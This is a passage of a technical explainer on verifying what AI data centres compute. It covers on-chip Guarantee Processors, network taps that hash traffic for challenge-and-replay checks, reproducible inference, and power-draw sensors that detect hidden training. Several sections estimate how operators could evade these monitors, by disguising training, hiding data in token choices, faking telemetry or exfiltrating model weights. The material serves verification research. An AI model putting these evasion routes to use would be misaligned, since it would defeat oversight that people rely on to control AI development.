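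Petrie and Aarne calculate that such a list takes about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes AI chips routinely exchange. In the serving example, each list should contain only four chips. Training across all the groups would quickly expand each list to 10,000 chips.

A full record of operations is much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes a second per chip, which comes to 100 megabytes a second for the 10,000 chips, or almost 9 terabytes a day. No single Guarantee Processor could store that for long. This is easier when the chips are serving a model, because each group can check its own record and pass on only a result. One processor would then collect the 2,500 results and sign a single status for the whole site.

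This last step needs a rule for chips that don't respond. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If every unresponsive chip set off an alarm, the verifier would get false alarms daily, but if the rule allowed 20 unresponsive chips, the operator could disconnect 20 and fine-tune a model on them. A battery-powered Guarantee Processor could solve much of this problem by continuing its record while disconnected and submitting it once reconnected. Inspectors would then only have to examine chips that were never reconnected.

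When the training job starts, the verifier receives its usual message with the status "changed" instead of "unchanged". The message doesn't show whether the operator is training or fine-tuning, on how many chips, or with what data. Those details stay in the receipts inside the building. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could study such receipts on site, under the operator's supervision, and leave with only what they remember. If the parties had chosen enforcement, the processors could have blocked the job.

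The example is a favourable case because the list of permitted operations is short and exact, but the automated checking it relies on was still a research problem in 2025. Petrie and Aarne considered solving it the most significant breakthrough to aim for and recommended simpler methods for faster deployment. Checking is harder for modern mixture-of-experts models, in which the route through the model depends on the input. The operator can't declare the whole calculation in advance, so the processor has to check it as it happens.

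### What the device cannot check

A Guarantee Processor has no information about what people do with a model's answers. Aarne and Petrie give the example of searching a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the calculation is the same whether the user wants to repair the system or break into it. An approved model on approved chips could therefore cause serious harm while the monitor kept reporting "unchanged".

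The processor is also limited to testing rules written as precise checks. A cap on the number of operations or a match with a committed file is easy to express. "No reinforcement learning" is harder, and nobody knows how to write a general check for "safe". Classifiers could cover some of the vaguer rules, but an operator who knows how a classifier works can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would conflict with the open design meant to make both sides trust the device. Petrie and Aarne propose storing records and retesting them with later classifiers, so that a cheat could never be sure of having escaped detection. They also suggest running a language model on site to review the records.

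Change detection avoids much of this difficulty, but some parts of the approved system may run on other hardware. A system prompt enters the AI chip with every request, so the processor could check that each request begins with the committed text. If a filter is itself an AI model running on monitored chips, the processor could check it too. A simple filter or web-search tool on an ordinary server is outside the enclosure, so detecting changes to it would require another method, such as attestation of that server.

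If a rule limits training runs to 10^26 operations, an operator could stop just below the limit, take out the half-trained weights, and bring them back disguised as training data for a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting in large amounts of data only if an auditor has inspected it or if its hash has been public for some time. They estimate that with a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months. An operator could also build one large system from several smaller models, each within the limits. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model and would set the limits with some margin.

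Chips without the device, including older chips, smuggled ones and any that a state makes in secret, produce no record. Aarne and Petrie think verifiers could partly make up for this by matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. A company that trained a model on other chips would then have trouble releasing it, but could still use it internally. A wider guarantee depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

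### Objections and replies

NVIDIA, the most prominent chipmaker, has publicly rejected remote controls in its products. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., says the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and criticises proposals for hardware that could disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. NVIDIA denied that they did. Because it sells to rival states, the company has a commercial reason to avoid such suspicion.

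A FlexHEG used only for verification wouldn't fit this description, because its design would be public and it couldn't stop the chip from working. The objection does apply to some versions designed for enforcement. In the 2024 design, a chip could stop working unless it received a firmware update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence for general use effectively has a remote off-switch.

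FlexHEG's designers propose that updates should need signatures from k of n parties, so that no state could impose rules alone. This protects owners from unwanted new rules, but not from a refusal to renew their chips' licences. If four of five states had to sign each licence, any two could shut down all the chips by withholding their signatures. To address this, the designers propose a permanent minimum set of rules that a chip can always return to, such as one that allows only small groups of chips to work together. But if someone found a security flaw in those rules, nobody could force owners to install the correction.

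A change monitor can avoid this problem. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are enough for verification, because each signed statement identifies the version of the rules used to produce it. The owner can examine the published code before installing an update, and the verifier can decide whether to accept statements from an older version.

Critics may also fear surveillance. Petrie and colleagues replied in 2024 that the device would send nothing unless the owner reviewed and approved it, and that it belonged in data centres rather than personal devices. A determined government could already monitor AI users by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and requiring them to watch their customers. The designers conceded, however, that the device could make mass surveillance more efficient. The 2025 overview also accepts that a government might force owners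 to share the device's statements. The need for the owner's permission would then offer little protection, and the owner would have to rely on legal limits and on strict limits to what the device can send.

The Guarantee Processor could also give attackers a new target. It has extensive access to the AI chip by design, so a hidden flaw in it could expose the weights. Petrie and colleagues want a very simple processor whose design anyone can study. It could operate offline, with staff bringing in occasional updates and taking out signed statements. They also argue that its encryption would protect weights from thieves inside the company and that the enclosure would block some physical attacks on the AI chip.

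Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two published encryption standards. For states that can't agree on one design, they suggest using two processors, one made by each side, which lock the device if their outputs differ. This could help against both leaks and false reports, since a compromised processor couldn't change the message unless the other's output matched. As an example, they say duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

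For chipmakers, the device means design work, possible delays and the risk of revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in cost under normal conditions, 5% to comply with regulations, and 20% with high-level support. They would limit the burden on chipmakers by using a separate processor that works with different makers' chips and treats them as black boxes. Customers may also pay for part of the work, since companies that want to protect their model weights already buy chips with encryption and attestation. They are less likely to pay for protection against the chip's owner, since they are the owner.

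## Network taps that record a data centre's traffic as hashes

Network taps copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, so an operator can add them to a building that is already running without changing the chips. A FlexHEG, by contrast, has to sit beside or inside every AI chip, which requires the chipmakers' help or years of waiting for new hardware. The most detailed plan for a network tap is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues propose for the data centre's outer boundary. It would send the verifier hashes of everything that enters or leaves the building, while the operator kept the data itself. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to account for the traffic behind it.

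Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not tested it in hardware. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. Most of the parts exist separately. The German stock exchange uses dozens of fast taps to record and timestamp trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packets. A treaty would probably require simpler circuits that are easier to secure. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nobody had built the message-removing function into such circuits by mid-2026.

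### A packet's path through the gateway

When a chatbot answers a customer's question, the answer can leave the data centre a word or so at a time. Each piece travels in a packet, which consists of a payload (the text) and headers (the addresses and serial numbers needed for delivery). The operator normally encrypts packets that cross the internet, but the gateway sits just inside the point where that encryption starts and ends, so it handles readable text. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys for later checks.

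The gateway first cleans the headers. Several header fields can take thousands of values without affecting delivery, so a sender could hide information in the choice of value. At 1,000 connections a second, one free bit per connection could leak about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway sets padding to zero and overwrites the other free fields with random numbers. It uses random numbers because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection, although predictable numbers would be easier to check. The gateway also keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right customer.

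Next, the gateway removes messages hidden in the timing. It holds the packets in a buffer and sends them on a fixed schedule as a new light signal, which also removes anything encoded in the light's polarisation. If the gateway sent whatever had arrived in each 10-millisecond interval, the operator could still hide messages in the number of packets per batch and the order in which different customers' packets were interleaved. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the number alone could carry up to 19 bits per batch, and the order potentially much more. They would therefore fix both in advance, so that the operator could signal only by opening and closing connections. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

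Finally, a hash processor computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the verifier along a separate fibre. It hashes only the payloads, so nobody has to store the random numbers in the headers. The device adds no time stamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives.

### Optical splitters and shared random numbers

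A device that handles all this traffic needs fast digital chips, and rival states have no accepted way to prove that such a chip is free of hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Each processor in the gateway belongs to one side, and the other side receives a copy of everything the processor sends.

Optical splitters copy the traffic. The simplest is two glass fibres fused together, so that part of the light crosses from one to the other and two receivers get the same signal. A splitter contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

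The verifier supplies the hash processor, and a splitter on the processor's output gives the operator a copy of every hash. The operator, which has the original traffic, recalculates the hashes to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The processor could still signal to the verifier through timing or the properties of its light, so the hashes pass through a re-timing stage that the operator supplies. The operator might alter the hashes at that stage, so a second splitter returns the re-timed signal to the processor, which compares it with what it sent.

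Another risk to the operator is that a malicious gateway might edit its customers' messages, all of which pass through the gateway. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests placing further splitters before and after the gateway so that the operator can compare the messages going in with those coming out.

Whoever chose the random numbers for the headers could hide a message in them, so each side supplies its own random number generator. The two generators exchange commitments to their numbers before revealing them, and the gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number, and the result is random as long as one side is honest. The generators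 prepare long lists of numbers in advance and the gateway uses them in strict order, so both sides can check through their splitters that each header contains the right number.

### How many hashes, and what they could reveal

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, or 2 × 10^8 tokens a second in total. They assume the least efficient arrangement, in which every token travels in its own packet of about 200 bytes and every packet gets its own 32-byte hash. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives:

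hashes: 2 × 10^8 × 32 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.0 × 10^17 bytes, or 200 petabytes

plaintext: 2 × 10^8 × 200 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes, or 1,260 petabytes

The verifier stores the hashes and the operator stores the plaintext. Hard drives for the plaintext would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. Sending several tokens per packet, or hashing many packets together, would reduce these amounts considerably.

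The stream of hashes carries far more data than the small status messages of other proposed monitors. At 256 bits per hash, it comes to 5.12 × 10^10 bits a second, or about 51 gigabits, while an hourly status has a capacity of 38 bits a day. Because this rate is too high to protect the operator's secrets, the operator has to rely on the fact that a hash doesn't reveal the data behind it, and on its own ability to recalculate every hash. A processor that sent stolen data in place of hashes could get a 1-terabyte model out of the building in under three minutes. The splitter would expose the substitution, but only after the data had left. It would be safer for the operator's re-timing stage to hold each hash until the operator has checked it.

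Hashing does not hide a very short text or a filter threshold, because the verifier can hash every possibility and look for a match. Language models typically choose from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can read every answer the data centre sends with a table of that many hashes.

Longer texts are safer because the number of possible token sequences grows quickly with length. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with one chip of the kind used to mine Bitcoin, which can calculate 2 × 10^14 hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. That is enough to try every three-token sequence and about a third of four-token sequences. Real text is easier to guess because only some tokens make sense after the previous ones. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each position, the same chip could try all six-token sequences in under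 an hour and a half, and about half of the seven-token sequences in a month. Trying all 10^30 ten-token sequences would take about 160 million years.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, which means customers would see their answers arrive in slightly larger pieces. Alternatively, the gateway could hash 100 packets together, which customers wouldn't notice. Grouping also helps protect stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, because an attacker could guess the whole phrase if a message contained nothing else.

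The operator needs the traffic to be hard to guess, and unpredictable details, such as the exact time of each answer, would help too. But the operator could hide data in any detail that the verifier can't predict, so the verifier wants the traffic to be as predictable as possible.

### Challenge and replay

The hashes stop the operator from altering its records afterwards, but they don't show whether anything has changed. To find out what the chips were doing, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator must track which prompts and answers went into each hash, because a group of packets may contain the end of one answer and the start of another.

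The data then go to a separate facility that repeats the computation. In the system overview, Cankaya places this facility inside the operator's own building but cuts it off from all other networks, so that customers' messages and model weights never leave the site. It could be as small as three server racks. A check would run as follows:

1. The verifier's request enters through a data diode.
2. The operator supplies the plaintext, the weights and the settings it says it used.
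3. At least three separate computers, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party, hash the plaintext and compare the result with the recorded hash.
4. Each computer reruns the model and checks that it gives the recorded answer, then checks the work against the agreed rules.
5. If the computers agree, their verdict leaves through a splitter, and both sides receive it.

The verifier's computer handles the operator's secrets but can't leak them, because nothing leaves unless the other computers have produced the same output. Each computer may use a fast commercial AI chip for intensive calculations, even if its owner distrusts the chip. A small, simple processor gives the chip the inputs but not the expected answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match without doing the calculation.

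If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out which. If the computers' results differ, no verdict is released. A rigged computer could give a different result to leak one bit, so Cankaya wants a limit on how often the results may differ.

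A failed replay can signal a change. If the operator commits to a model and a system prompt, then quietly replaces the model, the declared model will usually produce different tokens in the replay from those that customers received. An edited system prompt, one of the hardest changes to detect with other hardware, would cause a mismatch in the same way. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect detection, from only 300 tokens, of a provider compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each. A slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, was harder to detect. For one model, it was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of chip.

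The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 random checks will find at least one misreported record with probability 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96, however many records there are in total.

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
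|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick, and that a check always recognises a false one. The verifier will detect a change sooner if it checks more often. With 3,200 checks a day, an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records would have a 4% chance of going undetected for one day, and about a 1 in 600 chance of going undetected for two. An operator that switched models for every customer at noon would probably fail one of the first few checks after that. But if only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 300 chance of finding a false one.

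Checking takes a modest amount of computing power. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) assumes requests of 6,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token. Replaying 3,200 such requests in a day would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. Imitating an AI chip's arithmetic exactly would take at least ten times as much.

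### Data hidden in a model's answers

Repeating a computation on an AI chip often gives a slightly different result, which leaves the operator some room to hide data. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. These choices are easy to repeat if the operator records the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random numbers. Rounding errors in the computation are harder to repeat. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

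The same model can produce different text from the same input because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. But 0.004 + 0.004 is 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends partly on how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after that token then differs too.

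A replay can prevent one mismatched token from changing those after it by giving the model the recorded answer and checking each token against the model's prediction from the recorded text before it. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, there were usually only two or three alternatives. A verifier that accepts these mismatches as noise also has to accept them from an operator that has chosen them deliberately to carry a message.

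*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such a message could carry. The paper is about thieves who have taken over a company's servers, but the calculation also applies to a dishonest operator. For each position in an answer, it estimates how likely each token is to result from honest rounding errors, and counts the tokens a verifier would have to accept. If the verifier has to accept N tokens, the position can carry at most log2(N) bits. For a model with 30 billion weights, the limit was less than 0.5% of what the text could carry without any checks. A free choice from that model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens carries about 17 bits, so the checks leave about 0.1 bit per token.

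That is still a lot for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues apply the figure to 200,000 accelerators at full load:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10^7 bits a second, or 40 megabits

At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take 2.3 days to leave the data centre. Rinberg and colleagues estimated more than 200 days for a model of the same size because they assumed far less traffic. Both estimates are worst cases, in which the operator controls every answer and someone outside collects them all. The operator might also want to smuggle out an undeclared model's answers. In his research note on taps, Cankaya assumes that such text would need 16 to 32 bits per token. The hidden text could then amount to 0.3 to 0.6% of the declared output.

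The verifier could do better by looking for patterns across many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the classification by Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm triggered by the first token rated dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every honest server and missed the simpler of two attacks entirely. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so the test mainly shows that this step needs more care.

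Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a running score that rises when an answer contains mismatches that rounding seldom causes and falls slightly when it doesn't. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. They prove that the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set up the test. On four models, the method detected the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers and never raised a false alarm on an honest server. A more careful attacker, which knew the seed and deviated only where honest mismatches were common, sometimes escaped detection. On one model it sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. If an operator could keep that up across 200,000 accelerators, it could send out 12 megabits a second, or 1 terabyte in about eight days.

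The other remaining channels are small compared with these amounts. The operator could cut answers short and blame faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day among 200,000 accelerators, and estimate that the same number of staged failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, enough to leak a few encryption keys but not a model. Their design doesn't limit data hidden in incoming prompts, so an operator could still send instructions for secret work into the data centre.

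### Making inference reproducible

If a replay gave exactly the same result every time, the operator could no longer pass off a deliberate change as a rounding error, and the 0.1 bit per token would disappear. Engineers have found two ways to make replays exact.

One approach is to make the order of additions independent of how many requests the chip is handling. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published calculation routines that do this. With them, the model that had given 80 different answers gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs, but the routines were slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5% for the first version and 34% for a later one by another team, whereas Cankaya puts it at about 20% for the first version. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced all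 the requests processed with it to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

The slowdown has since shrunk. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that it had built such routines for its V4 model with minimal loss of speed. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that many fast routines already give the same result for any number of requests, and that the differences arise when the software switches between routines. Their system fixes the values that control this choice. It took 4 to 17% longer per token than ordinary software on two models, while existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

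The other way is to leave the software unchanged and record the information needed for the replay. Cankaya found that ordinary inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results when five things stay the same: the type of chip, the weights, the way the model is split across chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some models with heavily compressed weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they became ready.

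The replay doesn't need the same type of chip as the original run. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip, and it exactly reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion weights. A verifier could therefore check an operator's work without trusting Nvidia. The program doesn't yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading models. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when rerun on the same type of chip, so until then they could be replayed on matching hardware. Before training could be replayed, developers would have to avoid routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

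This method uses rounding errors as evidence. If an operator declares that a chip processed 63 requests together but secretly added one of its own, the rounding will often differ from that in a replay of the declared 63. The test doesn't catch every case, because some neighbouring numbers of requests give identical results. Software of the kind Thinking Machines Lab developed would remove this evidence, because its results are the same for any number of requests. An agreement might therefore have to specify which software the operator may use.

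Cankaya and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't need exact replay. The operator's chips would send the gateway about 50 candidate tokens with their scores, and the gateway would add a little random noise, enough to mask the rounding errors, before picking one. They estimate that this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token. The gateway would have to be more complicated, because it would help generate every answer.

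### Taps at the boundary and between the chips

Taps can also go on the networks inside the building, where they record other evidence but cost more. The costs below are Cankaya's estimates for materials, as a share of the data centre's total cost. They exclude the guarding needed to ensure that no link bypasses the taps.

| Where the taps go | What passes there | How much they can record | Cost | What they miss |
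|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | Prompts, answers, file transfers, staff commands | Everything | About 0.01% or less | Work whose results stay inside |
| Storage network | Models being loaded, training data, saved copies of a model in training | Everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% | Extra use of a model that is already loaded |
| Links between groups of chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% | Work that fits within one group |

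The boundary is cheap to monitor because text uses little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates that 256 accelerators serving a language model send out less than 1 gigabit a second, so 200,000 would send about 600 gigabits a second. He allows for 100 times as much traffic because he had no data on what else crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre. Even then, the equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The taps must also be reliable, since all the operator's business passes through them.

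Encryption could make boundary taps less useful. In a trusted execution environment, the hardware can hide the keys even from the operator, who then couldn't decrypt the recorded traffic for a replay. Most AI data centres don't yet encrypt their internal traffic this way, but Nvidia plans to extend this protection across its systems. A verifier that wanted both attestation and taps might have to ask for the tapped links to be exempt from encryption.

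There is too much traffic between the chips to record all of it. The links that connect one group of 256 accelerators with others can carry about 205 terabits a second, and any delay would slow down the work. Cankaya proposes splitters that divert 5 to 10% of the light from each link. An optical switch would pass the signal from one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder, which would capture about 0.01% of the traffic. Even this small sample can reveal a lot, because a block of gradients contains so many numbers that it is practically unique to one step of one training run. The operator would label each block in advance, and a partial replay could check whether the label was true.

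The splitters may not work on these links. Many of the links have little light to spare, and even a small loss would raise the failure rate across a large data centre. Some operators use a cheaper type of fibre for short distances, which hardly tolerates splitting, so they would have to replace the equipment at both ends. Fitting such taps worldwide would take about 390,000 optical switches, but manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with the boundary, adding the storage network within about a year, and leaving the links between chips until last.

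Copper cables are a bigger obstacle because electrical signals are harder to split than light. Nvidia already connects 72 accelerators in one rack by copper and plans racks with 576. Tapping these cables would require help from the company that makes the network switches or signal boosters. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in one group, partly through optical links that are also hard to split. An entire training run for a leading model could take place within such a group without using the links between groups. Boundary and storage taps might still record the training data going in and the weights coming out.

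## Detecting changed workloads from power and current

Because every AI chip draws power, a sensor on the supply cable can respond to work that never crosses a tapped network, including work in tightly connected groups of chips whose copper links are hard to tap. The sensor measures changes in current, and software can often distinguish training a model from serving one by the pattern of those changes. Most earlier studies of such patterns assumed that operators weren't hiding anything, but in 2026 researchers began testing the method against operators who disguise their work, mostly on single chips.

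### Why training and inference draw power differently

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch, so its power draw changes from moment to moment with its calculations. Training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

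High energy use doesn't prove that a chip is training, because it might just be serving more customers. Changes in energy use over time are more informative. When training updates the model's weights, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and calculates relatively little. This phase distinguishes training more than anything else, according to Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

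Training on thousands of chips also makes their power draw rise and fall together, because the chips all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this as a cycle of about one second, with power dropping by about 30% during the exchange.

Inference has two phases. While the model reads a prompt (called prefill), the chip's calculating speed limits how fast the work gets done, and power draw is high. While the model generates an answer (called decode), the chip spends more time waiting for memory and draws less power. But requests constantly join and leave the batch that a chip is processing, so serving many customers normally produces no steady rhythm in the power draw.

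### Why the sensor sits outside the chip

AI chips already measure their own power and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while running a hidden job. Better analysis of the readings would not help against this.

An external probe can measure current without connecting to the chip's software. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a power cable. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a small voltage in the loop. As long as the verifier can keep the operator from tampering with the probe, the operator can alter the reading only by altering the current, which means running the work differently.

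Such sensors can go on existing chips. Baker and colleagues think small error margins might require one sensor per chip, or millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. They expect methods of this kind, even at their best, to suit only agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

### Two ways to interpret the readings

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to interpret the readings. In one, the verifier collects labelled examples of training and inference and uses them to fit a classifier, a program that assigns each new reading to a category. The classifier has to work on the operator's chips, where the models and software may differ from those in the examples. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to be able to fool a simple classifier by accepting a modest loss of efficiency, such as 20% slower training.

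Another approach gives an inspector temporary access to the operator's code to confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record their power draw as a reference. After that, the verifier needs only the power readings, and any large departure from the recording leads to another code inspection. To stay hidden, training would have to resemble that operator's permitted work, which is harder than just not looking like training. But the inspector has to return after every major change to the permitted work, and may struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that is running.

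An alarm from a reference check is also closer to what a change monitor has to report. It means that the workload is not the declared one, whereas a classifier's alarm means that the workload looks like training.

### Classifiers that recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari classified workloads using the chips' built-in sensors. They recorded nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine models of Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work). Their data covers 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours, including ordinary training, inference with models of up to several hundred billion weights, and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest, takes a vote among 400 decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

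The team then ran five rounds in which it designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and retrained the classifier on them. To estimate how the classifier would handle a new disguise, the team left each of 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted family was 92%. Detection was at least 99.6% for every disguise that ran training on several GPUs at once, partly because the traffic between chips was detectable. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, which came from an evader who could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught every disguise once it had been trained on examples of it.

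These results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who owns the chips could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari want hardware that prevents tampering with the counters, signs the readings and checks the monitoring software at start-up. Data centres don't yet have this protection, so the study is better evidence of how much information the signals contain than of how well a verifier could use them today.

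Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe removes that assumption. They measured the current in the auxiliary power cables of one Nvidia H200 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings cover 25 workloads unrelated to AI and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each during inference and three kinds of training. A random forest first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

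Most of the useful information was below 20,000 cycles a second, and reducing the sampling rate 256-fold hardly affected the result. A practical sensor could therefore be much slower than the laboratory one. Every training recording contained at least one complete update of the weights, which favours the classifier.

The researchers tested four ways of disguising training in another 680 recordings. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixes light fine-tuning with LoRA into a larger amount of inference, which makes the updates short and rare, and the classifier detected it 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip during an update raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule after they saw the weakness, and an operator could look for a way around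 it. Across all four disguises, training ran 28 to 69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning.

Classifiers may also fail on permitted work that was missing from the data used to fit them. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published data and applied them to his own recordings from an H200. The classifier fitted to data that included disguised workloads detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of prefill as training. The classifier fitted without disguised workloads accepted nearly all the prefill but completely missed one of the three shared runs. A verifier couldn't have predicted either result from the original data.

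### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on a building's main supply would be easier to install and guard than thousands of probes, but it measures only the combined draw of everything inside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether the rhythm of a large training run would still be detectable in that total. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one running a main job, either training or inference, with eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

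A search for a peak at one fixed frequency does badly, because the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. The researchers instead used a tracking method from passive sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and calculates the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces that gives the highest score

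V = (1/N) [Σ L − Σ d]

where N is the number of pieces, L is how far the chosen frequency stands out in a piece (on a logarithmic scale), and d is the number of frequency steps between neighbouring pieces. A real rhythm is strong and moves slowly, so it scores well. Random noise can be strong in any one piece, but following it takes large jumps, which reduce the score.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training when its threshold was set so that 1% of windows without training caused a false alarm. It would need only a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

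Only one of eight types of disguise, an extremely irregular training schedule, often defeated the tracker. The most effective version hid 73% of five-minute windows. It made the model learn less from the same data, though it didn't slow the chips down. In an experiment with a small, 30-million-weight model, two versions needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result. Retuning the training settings for the version that needed 93% more reduced the extra computation only to 81%.

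The verifier can also combine many windows. At a 1% error rate, the 288 five-minute windows in a day would produce about three false alarms, so Kimpson and colleagues give each window a weight of

e = 1 / (2√p)

where p is the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They multiply the weights together and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the product, while one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five of those in a row are enough. If the windows are independent, the chance that a facility with no large training run ever causes an alarm is at most one in 1,000. The test caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remainder would probably have escaped however long it watched.

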